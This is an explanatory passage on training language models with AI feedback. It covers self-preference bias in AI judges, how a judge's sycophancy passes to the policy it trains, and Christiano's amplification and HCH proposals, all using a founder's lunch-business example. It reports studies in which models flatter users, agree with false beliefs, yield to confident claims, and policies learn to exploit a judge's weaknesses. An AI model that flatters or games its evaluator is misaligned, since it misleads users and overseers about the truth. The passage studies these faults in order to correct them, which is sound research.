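A judge with higher overall accuracy can therefore train a worse policy for some users. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 resemble the founder's choice. Human raters pick the better response 60% of the time in every kind of comparison, with independent errors. An AI judge picks it 95% of the time in the other 9,000 comparisons but 10% of the time in the 1,000 like hers. Its overall accuracy is 86.5%, compared with 60% for the raters.

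A preference model fitted to the human raters' labels scores the blunt review $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the kind one. A model fitted to the AI judge's labels scores the kind review $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ higher. If the assistant starts out equally likely to write either review and $\beta = 0.5$, it ends up writing 2.25 blunt reviews for every kind one with the human labels, and 81 kind reviews for every blunt one with the AI labels.

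The raters would lose this advantage if they shared a mistaken first impression. Several AI judges could help if their leanings differ, as Llama's and Gemma's do. But Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked principles broadly similarly.

Developers can cancel position bias by swapping the order of the responses, without knowing which one is better. The balance between honesty and support has no such neutral setting, so somebody has to find out how much weight the founder would give each.

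## Do AI judges favour their own answers?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Suppose the model judging the founder's two reviews wrote the kind one, and another company's model wrote the blunt one. If the judge picks the kind review, it may have given support more weight than honesty, or it may be showing self-preference. The founder has no reason to care which model wrote a review, so self-preference makes the judge depart from her judgment for a reason she would never endorse. AI feedback is especially prone to this bias because the judge is often a copy of the policy or a closely related model.

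### Why win rates mislead

The obvious measure is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. But a strong model's answers may simply be better. Suppose a model writes the better answer in 80% of pairs and judges 90% of pairs correctly, whoever wrote the answers. It picks its own answer in

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

or 74% of pairs, without any bias.

Researchers can instead look only at pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse, since picking it is then a mistake. But a model's answers tend to fail on questions it finds hard, and on those questions it is also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compare such a judge to a student facing a multiple-choice question they couldn't have answered unaided. A judge that guesses will pick the worse answer half the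 time, whether or not that answer is its own.

They therefore define self-preference as an excess probability, which is how much more likely a judge is to pick its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\,\big]$$

Here $o_J$ is the judge's own answer to question $x$, $o_K$ is another model's answer, and $o_R$ is a reference answer better than both. The function $s_J(x, a, b)$ is the probability that the judge picks $a$ over $b$. The judge compares $o_J$ and $o_K$ separately with $o_R$, not with each other. Both comparisons involve the same hard question, so a judge that only guesses scores zero.

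### How much survives the control

The best-known early evidence came from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that models could recognise their own news summaries and favoured them, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. This suggested that a judge might recognise its own answers when grading them.

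Roytburg and colleagues repeated those tests and three other earlier experiments with the new control, using 16 models and nine datasets. The results varied widely, as three of their cases show:

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
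| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The smaller Llama model made judging mistakes regardless of which model had written the wrong answer, while the larger one was much more lenient toward its own wrong answers. GPT-4 judged its own poor summaries more harshly than other models' poor summaries, the opposite of what the early work would predict. That result is based on 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, but the results on a second news dataset were in the same direction.

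Across all the experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining 10.4% came disproportionately from larger models. This remainder persisted when the researchers used only answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own. So a judge treating its own wrong answer as correct can't fully explain the preference, and something about the wording or reasoning probably contributes.

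### Answers of equal quality

Roytburg and colleagues studied how judges treat bad answers, while Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked at answers of about the same quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with others scored within a quarter of a point of them, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

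Seven of the twenty models were poor judges, with less than 80% accuracy even when one answer was clearly better. Of the other thirteen, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 percentage points, four disfavoured them by more than 8, and three fell in between. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

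*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models and found that all of them favoured their own answers. The models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The main measure compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give that same answer, so writing better answers does not by itself make a model look biased. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

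| Judge | Rivals it ranks below its own answer | Positions its own answer gains | Points its own answer gains (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

By win rate, Opus appears to favour its own answers most, and Qwen only modestly. But the other judges also rank Opus's answers first, and Qwen rates its own weak answers slightly higher than the other judges do. Terra gives its own answers fewer points than the other judges do, yet ranks them more than two places higher. This can happen when a strict judge marks down rival answers even further.

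The other seven judges can be wrong, however. If Sol noticed a medical strength in its answers that the other models missed, this measure would count its good judgment as bias. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues can't yet tell how much of the 1.22 positions is error.

### Labels without any writing

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, style, character or setting, and asked them to choose the 20 most useful for a story. Each model did this 30 times. The selections contained no text written by a model, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

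The ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 without knowing its source. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, but other judges also gave the good selectors high scores. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each selector and the strictness of each judge, an advantage of 0.18 points remained. It fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. They also found no significant average effect when they kept all ten judges and let the bias differ between them. However, the bias varied a good deal from judge to judge, so an average of zero doesn't mean every judge was neutral.

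In the second experiment, each judge scored selections to which it had previously given similar scores. This time the prompt described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the descriptions were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, while the true source made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, but Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores for those selections, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's.

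When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### How the results fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as self-preference. A model that favours medical answers beginning with the dosage will write its answers that way and rank such answers highly, even without recognising its own work or taking authorship into account. Both the ranking measure and the comparison of equally good answers include this shared taste. The story experiment left much less room for it because every selection used the same ready-made sentences, and the average preference vanished in that experiment.

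The text itself therefore seems to cause most of the self-preference, which also explains why hiding names did so little in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who had written each answer, self-preference fell by about 8%. Labels had a strong effect in the story experiment, but there the phrase "your own selection" directly identified the judge as the author, whereas a judge shown eight product names has to identify its own. Judges may also correct for an obvious conflict of interest.

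It is less clear whether judges favour their own text because it is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares judges' own outputs with equally familiar outputs from other models. On its measure, a ratio above 1 means that a judge favours itself. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was 1.03 for medical conversations and 1.48 for programming. Familiarity might therefore explain nearly all of the bias in medical conversations but leave much of it unexplained in programming. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own. This doesn't show that recognition causes the bias, because the outputs a judge recognises may also be the ones most typical of its taste.

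### Relatives and shared mistakes

A judge may also favour models related to it. In the medical study, which included two models from each of four developers, judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's verdicts on itself. Combining it with the earlier figure gives a rough idea of the sibling's part. Let $a$ be the number of positions by which a model lifts its own answer, relative to judges from other families, and let $s$ be the lift from its sibling. Then

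$$\frac{a+s}{2} = 1.27, \qquad a - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22$$

The second equation subtracts $s/7$ because the sibling was one of the seven outside judges. The solution is $a \approx 1.4$ and $s \approx 1.2$. If both averages cover the same rankings, a sibling favours an answer nearly as much as the model that wrote it does.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns among 12 models that caption images. Each favoured its own captions more than the other judges did. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen tended to favour each other, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that reused some of its training data or components. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other's captions, possibly because they had learned from similar data, though neither company discloses enough to check.

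One caption shows how a judge can miss an error it would make itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the other judges gave this caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks.

A false belief shared by the assistant and the judge can do more harm than a shared oversight. If both tend to forget the cost of a courier, a single draft that mentions delivery can remind the judge. But suppose both believe that a courier costs $3 a lunch when the real price is $6. A review that promises the founder a profit of $2 on every sale then looks accurate to the judge, who marks down the blunt review because it gives the real price.

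### When the judge trains its own relative

If an AI judge favoured its own writing by a fixed amount, the bias would do little harm in some pipelines. In Constitutional AI and in Kimi K2's self-critique, both responses in a comparison come from the same model. If the judge raises both scores by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, so the bias doesn't affect what the policy learns. The bias matters when developers compare responses from several models, because the policy then learns from the labels to write like the judge.

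A liking for familiar text doesn't cancel, since one response is usually more typical of the model than the other. Suppose the judge shares the starting policy's weights and its score is $q(x,y) + \gamma \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is the quality of the response and $\gamma$ is the strength of the liking. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1+\gamma/\beta}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

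The exponent on $\pi_0$ is now greater than 1, so training exaggerates the policy's initial habits. Suppose the assistant initially writes four kind reviews for every blunt one. The judge correctly rates the blunt review 1.39 points higher, the same gap that an 80% verdict implies, and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Liking for familiar text (γ) | Reviews after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 blunt for every kind one |
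| 0.5 | Equal numbers |
| 0.75 | 2 kind for every blunt one |

In the last row, the judge correctly identifies the blunt review as better but still trains the assistant to write the kind review more often. The values of $\gamma$ are illustrative, because how strongly a judge prefers familiar text depends on the model and the task.

The matched control subtracts a judge's errors about other models' answers, which is right for finding out whether authorship matters. For training, however, the relevant figure is the judge's total error rate. Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong exam answers over correct ones 65% of the time, and a policy with the same weights would receive all of those mistaken rewards, not just the 23 percentage points left after the subtraction. Even a judge with no self-preference can train a policy badly if it can't recognise the policy's errors.

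The studies by Ansari, Roytburg, Yang, Chae and Koyama and their colleagues all measured verdicts without training a policy on them. Chae and colleagues cite earlier evidence that self-preference grows during self-refinement, but there a model revises its own answers without any change to its weights. The study by Ye and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect on training. An outside judge found that their medical model improved more when it graded itself than when a fixed copy of the original model graded it. So a shared origin need not ruin training, at least when physicians have written detailed criteria. But both of those graders were related to the policy, as were the PaLM 2 judges in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, so neither comparison isolates the harm from using a related judge. Isolating it would require two equally accurate judges, one related to the policy and one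 not, and experts to assess the policies trained with each.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Hiding authorship is easy and removes the effect of labels. A prompt that asks a model to grade "your previous answer" includes the kind of label that shifted scores in the story experiment, so developers have good reason to leave it out. But the bias in the medical study appeared even with names hidden. Having another model rewrite every response in a uniform style before the judge sees it could disguise authorship further, but it might also erase the difference between a kind review and a blunt one, which the founder cares about.

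Having judges compare answers one criterion at a time can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. In four models with a strong self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, without making them noticeably worse at spotting clearly better answers. In the medical study, however, self-preference was about the same with a rubric as without one. Asking judges to reason before they answer had mixed results in two of the studies and sometimes made the bias worse.

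Using a judge from another model family removes direct self-preference and most of the favouritism toward siblings. The rough estimate above suggests that switching to a sibling instead would remove only about a sixth of the bias. But a judge from another family still has its own preferences, and training pulls the policy toward them. After enough training, the policy may come to write like the judge, which would make the two less independent. Preferences like those between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also show that a judge from a different company isn't necessarily independent.

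Panels dilute the bias of any one member. If GPT-5.6 Sol lifts its own answer by 2.94 positions relative to seven other judges, the average of all eight moves by 2.94/8, or about 0.37. But the remaining bias depends on which models are in the panel. Koyama and colleagues built panels of captioning judges and measured their bias on a scale where 0 means none. GPT-4o alone scored 1.08, but a panel of GPT-4o and the heavily biased InternVL2.5 scored 1.31. Adding three more models reduced the score to 0.15, and the larger panel agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did. This method still relied on people, because the researchers set the members' weights using about 26,000 human ratings. Panels also don't correct errors that all their members share, so if every member had learned that couriers charge $3, the panel would still approve the review that promises the founder a profit.

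## Does a judge's sycophancy pass to the model it trains?

*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear, or agreeing with them, at the expense of accuracy. For example, a judge with accurate information about courier prices may still choose the review that predicts a profit because that review matches the founder's view. Sycophancy can get into AI feedback in three ways.

A judge can reward agreement. The founder writes that she is sure she will keep $5 a lunch, and the judge scores the kind review higher for confirming this. A judge can also accept claims in the text it reads because they are stated confidently. The kind review asserts, without evidence, that her $7 already covers delivery, and the judge scores the review as if this were true. A judge can also learn a preference for flattery from the people whose ratings trained it. If they liked reviews that opened with "What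 a brilliant idea", it may score such openings highly even when the founder has given no opinion of her plan. These faults overlap, since a preference learned from raters is one reason a judge might reward agreement, but they call for different remedies.

### Judges that reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, generated a persuasive answer that agreed with a user who believed it. The preference model scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. The 45% is better evidence of sycophancy, because a bare correction is also less informative. The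 model's helpfulness labels came from people and its harmlessness labels came from an AI judge, so the test can't show which labels taught it to prefer agreement.

Later preference models have the same fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, four close to the best available. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion, so ignorance can't explain errors made after a suggestion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

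General-purpose models that act as judges may favor flattery more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and had a model rewrite answers to make them more flattering while changing as little else as possible. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. All three models are now old, but the result suggests that replacing human raters with an AI judge may not remove the bias toward flattery from the labels.

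### Judges that give way

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared how models treat the same argument in two settings. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers showed it another model's reasoning for a different answer, either as a user's objection or beside the original answer with a request to pick the more accurate one. Seven of the eight models accepted the reasoning more often when it came as a user's objection. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, switched 86% of the time in conversation and 57% as a judge.

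An AI judge normally compares answers side by side, which is the safer of the two settings, but it can still be sycophantic there. When their original answer was right, the models still chose the incorrect challenger in 13% to 56% of these comparisons. Some of these errors may come from weak reasoning rather than deference.

Persuasive text can also mislead a judge when no user is pressuring it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) held an image, a question and an answer fixed, and varied only the answer's explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. A policy can therefore benefit from this weakness by learning to write plausible explanations, without learning to manipulate.

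Preference models also favour confident wording. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left them otherwise unchanged. All five preference models favoured a wrong answer stated plainly over the same answer with the hedge. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

### A taste learned from raters

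Sharma and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons by human raters. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from them. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful responses.

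In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement. They used an AI grader to score how far responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was sound.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Agrees equally | Agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
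| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of that agreement was appropriate because the user was right. On false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. Raters' taste for flattery therefore depends heavily on who they are and what instructions they receive, so not every judge must inherit it.

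Bharadwaj and colleagues found that preference models chose flattering rewrites about as often as people did, which is consistent with the models inheriting this preference from human raters. The general-purpose judges they tested chose flattering rewrites far more often, so inheritance from similar raters can't be the whole explanation. Those judges had been through several kinds of training, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

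### How a 60% lean becomes 98%

Suppose a judge compares answers of equal quality and prefers the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. A preference model fitted to the judge's labels scores the agreeing answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Training to the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so a policy that agreed half the time would agree 98% of the time after training.

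| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

This calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that the preference model reproduces the judge's bias perfectly, and that all agreeing answers get one score and all disagreeing answers another. It also assumes that the answers are equally good. If the judge scored the blunt review 0.5 higher for accuracy, that would outweigh the 0.41 for agreement, and the share of kind reviews would fall from 50% to 28%. A small bias toward agreement does the most damage when the judge can't tell that one answer is better.

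Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption that all agreeing answers score the same. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers that the starting policy writes, and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting answers. They prove that the optimal policy agrees more than the starting policy exactly when

$$m_1 > m_0$$

When $\beta$ is large, training favours whichever kind of answer has the higher average score. When $\beta$ is small, a few very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correcting review scores 0.3, while 99 in 100 agreeing reviews score 0 and the other, an exceptionally tactful one, scores 1. At $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is 1.02 and $m_0$ is 1.35, so training favours correction. At $\beta = 0.1$, $m_1$ is 221 and $m_0$ is 20, so the odds of agreeing rise elevenfold. A developer who checked only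 average scores would think this judge was safe, because correcting reviews score higher on average.

The 60% lean probably also varies from prompt to prompt. Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models prompts in which the user held a false belief, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, taking more samples increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The 98% is therefore a possible result on prompts where the judge favors agreement, while on other prompts the same pressure makes the policy more likely to correct the user.

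### Changing only the judge

All of this makes it likely that a sycophantic judge trains a sycophantic policy. A direct test would change only the judge during training and measure how sycophantic the resulting policy is.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to testing this. They searched thousands of values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote scoring rubrics for these values. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a paired rubric that favoured its opposite. The researchers trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on the scores a judge gave under each rubric, then tested them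 on about 3,300 new prompts.

After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained with the 20 original rubrics agreed when they shouldn't have 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained with the opposite rubrics. The gap grew steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. The original rubric produced the higher rate for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

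Sycophancy in a judge's instructions does reach the policy, but the effect in this experiment was small. The difference in the averages corresponds to about 13% higher odds of undeserved agreement, whereas the worked example with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplied the odds by 58. The gap was still widening when the short training run ended. But the researchers had picked the values to produce an effect, and for 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

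That experiment changed what the judge was told to reward. A judge's own sycophantic leaning could also pass to the policy, and two studies of simpler traits suggest how. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a model write pairs of number lists. In each pair, they labelled as better the list whose probability under a judge model rose more when the judge was told that it loved cats. Training on those labels raised the model's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9. Results for other animals were less consistent.

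Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar with scores during reinforcement learning. The policy wrote only numbers or invented syllables, and two judges differed only in their favourite animal. The policy's preference moved detectably toward the judge's in 17 of 46 valid combinations of models, text types and animals. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. The shifts were small and rarely changed which animal the policy named when asked. The effect was less regular with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the policy had moved toward the judge in four of twelve cases and away from it in two.

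Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was a different model from the policy. This result offers little reassurance about sycophancy. In these experiments, a love of cats has to pass through meaningless numbers, but flattery is visible in the text of a review, so any judge biased toward flattery can reward it.

There is also evidence that judges cause only part of a model's sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The starting point matters because, as the table above shows, a judge's bias toward agreement does far more harm to a policy that already agrees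 half the time than to one that almost never does.

Direct evidence that a judge's sycophancy passes to a policy is still thin. A better experiment would use two judges that are equally accurate when users state no opinion but differ in how often they back a user's mistake. One way to make such a pair is to train both on the same human ratings, but with the excess wins for flattering answers removed from one judge's copy. Each judge would then train several copies of the same policy, on the same prompts and at several values of $\beta$. People with access to the facts would assess the results, since an AI grader might also be sycophantic. Further runs could hide users' opinions from both judges, or remove confident but unsupported claims from the responses. These would show how much of the damage comes from judges rewarding agreement with the user and how much from judges yielding to confident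 claims in the responses.

### Remedies aimed at the judge

The simplest remedy is to add a principle against flattery, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. Sharma and colleagues tried something similar by putting a user's request for truthful answers, and the assistant's promise to give them, before each conversation that the Claude 2 preference model scored. The model then selected less sycophantic answers, but it still did far worse than a hypothetical perfect judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the top-ranked of 4,096 answers was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary preference model and about 25% with the perfect judge. The perfect judge still chose some sycophantic answers, presumably because the policy had been instructed to be sycophantic and had written no truthful answer in those cases.

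The Llama experiment also suggests that sycophancy is easier to add than to remove. The original rubrics raised undeserved agreement by 2.0 points relative to a neutral judge, while the opposite rubrics lowered it by 1.0. However, the opposite of empathy isn't accuracy, so the experiment didn't directly test a rule against flattery.

Such a rule can also go too far, because a review that agrees with the founder is right if she has priced the courier correctly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement only when the user's belief is false. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$, which equals the 0.41 lead in the 60% example. With that penalty, the policy would still agree half the time, as it did before training. Applying the penalty requires a way to tell false beliefs from true ones, and failing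 to do that was much of the judge's error.

Developers can retrain a preference model on pairs that mark the flattering version as worse, without writing a rule. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for flattery and four other biases. It reduced the average gap between how often the models and people chose the biased version, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction for user agreement from inside their preference models. The same method worked for length and hedging, but it could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

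Hiding the user's opinion from the judge looks more promising for judges that reward agreement. Because of how Fein and colleagues designed their tests, hiding it would have restored the right verdict every time. But it is hard to decide what to hide. The judge's input can leave out the founder's statement that she is sure of a profit, but it has to include her wish to protect her savings and give her brother a job, or the verdict can't be faithful to her values. It also has to include any facts she supplies, such as a courier's quote. Even with her statement removed, a review that begins "You're right to expect a healthy profit" reveals her opinion.

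Hiding the founder's opinion doesn't protect the judge from a confident false claim in the review itself. The judge also has to check the facts, preferably before it reads either review, because a plausible explanation can distort a later check. It could calculate the profit on each lunch from the founder's figures and a courier's price list, then compare both reviews with the result. The study by Chen and colleagues supports this approach, since reference answers greatly improved judging there. But a judge can know the right answer and still prefer the wrong one, as the five preference models did, so the instructions should make the calculated result binding, though it doesn't settle how gently to tell the founder that she will lose money.

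### Would the idealized overseer be free of it?

An overseer with several hours, a spreadsheet and a courier's price list would probably notice that $7 doesn't cover delivery. The founder might enjoy the kind review at first, but praise that depends on leaving out a cost would lose its appeal once she had thought it over. If she still wanted some encouragement after learning the facts, giving it would not be sycophancy.

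Flattery about her own judgment is harder for the founder to escape, because she is rating reviews of her own plan. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because any misconception in the prompt is then the rater's own. When an approval-directed assistant serves one person, that person does both. More time to think may help the founder less than talking to someone who doesn't share her hopes, since she could easily spend an afternoon finding reasons for what she already believed.

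Christiano's overseer was also meant to have assistants, and their sycophancy matters as much as hers. In Kim and Khashabi's tests, models gave up a correct answer 76% of the time on average when a user replied only "The answer should be" and a different option. If the founder told such an assistant that her profit should be $5 a lunch, it would quite likely agree, and she would count its agreement as independent support for her plan.

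## How does a single AI judge differ from a tree of assisted overseers?

If the founder's assistants tend to agree with her, somebody has to oversee them. In a plan Christiano published in December 2014, she oversees them herself, with their help. He called this *bootstrapping*.

Suppose Arthur has to choose between the two reviews and needs to estimate how the founder would rate each. While she considers her rating, she may ask Arthur questions, such as what couriers charge. Answering is also an action, so Arthur gives the answer she would rate highest on reflection, and she may consult Arthur again during that reflection. Her approval therefore governs all the help she gets, and the rule defines this whole regress before Arthur acts.

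Nobody has to carry out the regress in full. Each time Arthur proposes an action, the system has some chance of asking the founder for a rating, and Arthur learns to predict her ratings from these samples. Arthur is little help to her at first. As its answers improve, she judges better with its help than she did alone, and Arthur then learns from the better ratings. Christiano expected this to continue until the technology, rather than the overseer, set the limit.

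An AI judge usually reads one prompt and gives one verdict. It has nobody to consult, and no person reconsiders the verdict before the policy learns from it.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, an essay he had first posted in 2016, gave the regress a name and a definition. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on:

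$$\text{HCH}(Q) = H(Q;\ \text{HCH})$$

Here $H(Q; M)$ is the answer Hugh gives to question $Q$ when he can consult $M$. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had many problems. On this definition, considered judgment is the answer produced at the top of the tree.

One reader asked how the recursion could end, since if Hugh responds by asking the machine, every copy of him will do the same. Another replied that it ends if each copy answers the questions he can and splits the others into simpler ones, as a mathematician might prove a conjecture by asking for three lemmas. The first reader still saw no gain, since the tree would only give Hugh the answer he would have reached alone, but faster. That may be true if Hugh has unlimited time, but if he has only one afternoon, he could well reach a different answer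 once copies of him had worked through the parts.

Nobody can build HCH, so Christiano described three versions that somebody could build:

- In HCH^P, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCH^P. It only ever predicts one person's step, which is easier to arrange than predicting the output of the whole tree, though generally less accurate.
- In max-HCH^A, a reinforcement learning algorithm A looks for the output that a person would rate highest after consulting max-HCH^A.
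- In HCH^market, a prediction market takes the place of the algorithm.

Max-HCH is the closest of the three to current training, and replacing the person in it with a language model that consults nobody gives RLAIF. None of the three can be more capable than the algorithm or traders it is built on. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably match its algorithm's capability and that the other two probably couldn't. He was also unsure that they would stay faithful to the person, because an overseer who protects her interests by rejecting whatever she doesn't understand gets less out of the system.

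### One question, down the tree and back

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) shows how a question can be divided, using the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. The person choosing can ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance, and how to weigh present against future costs. The construction question splits again into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs.

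The founder's choice between her reviews divides in the same way. Each question in this table goes to a separate copy of her:

| Level | Question | Answer passed back up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which review serves me better? | The blunt one |
| 2 | Are the figures behind each review right? | The kind one leaves out the cost of delivery |
| 3 | What do I keep from each lunch? | $12 − $7 − $6 = −$1 |
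| 4 | What do couriers here charge? | $6 a lunch |
| 2 | What happens to my savings if I go ahead? | They shrink, even before I pay rent |
| 3 | How much would I lose in a year? | $12,000, at 50 lunches on each of 240 days |
| 2 | Would the blunt review put me off a plan worth fixing? | It stings, but it says what to fix |

The copy who looks up courier prices never sees the reviews, so their tone can't sway her. The copy at the top sees only three short answers and has to decide how much a sting matters compared with her savings. Christiano and colleagues point out that combining the answers about the transport system requires similar value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. They wanted the model to learn these judgments along with the facts.

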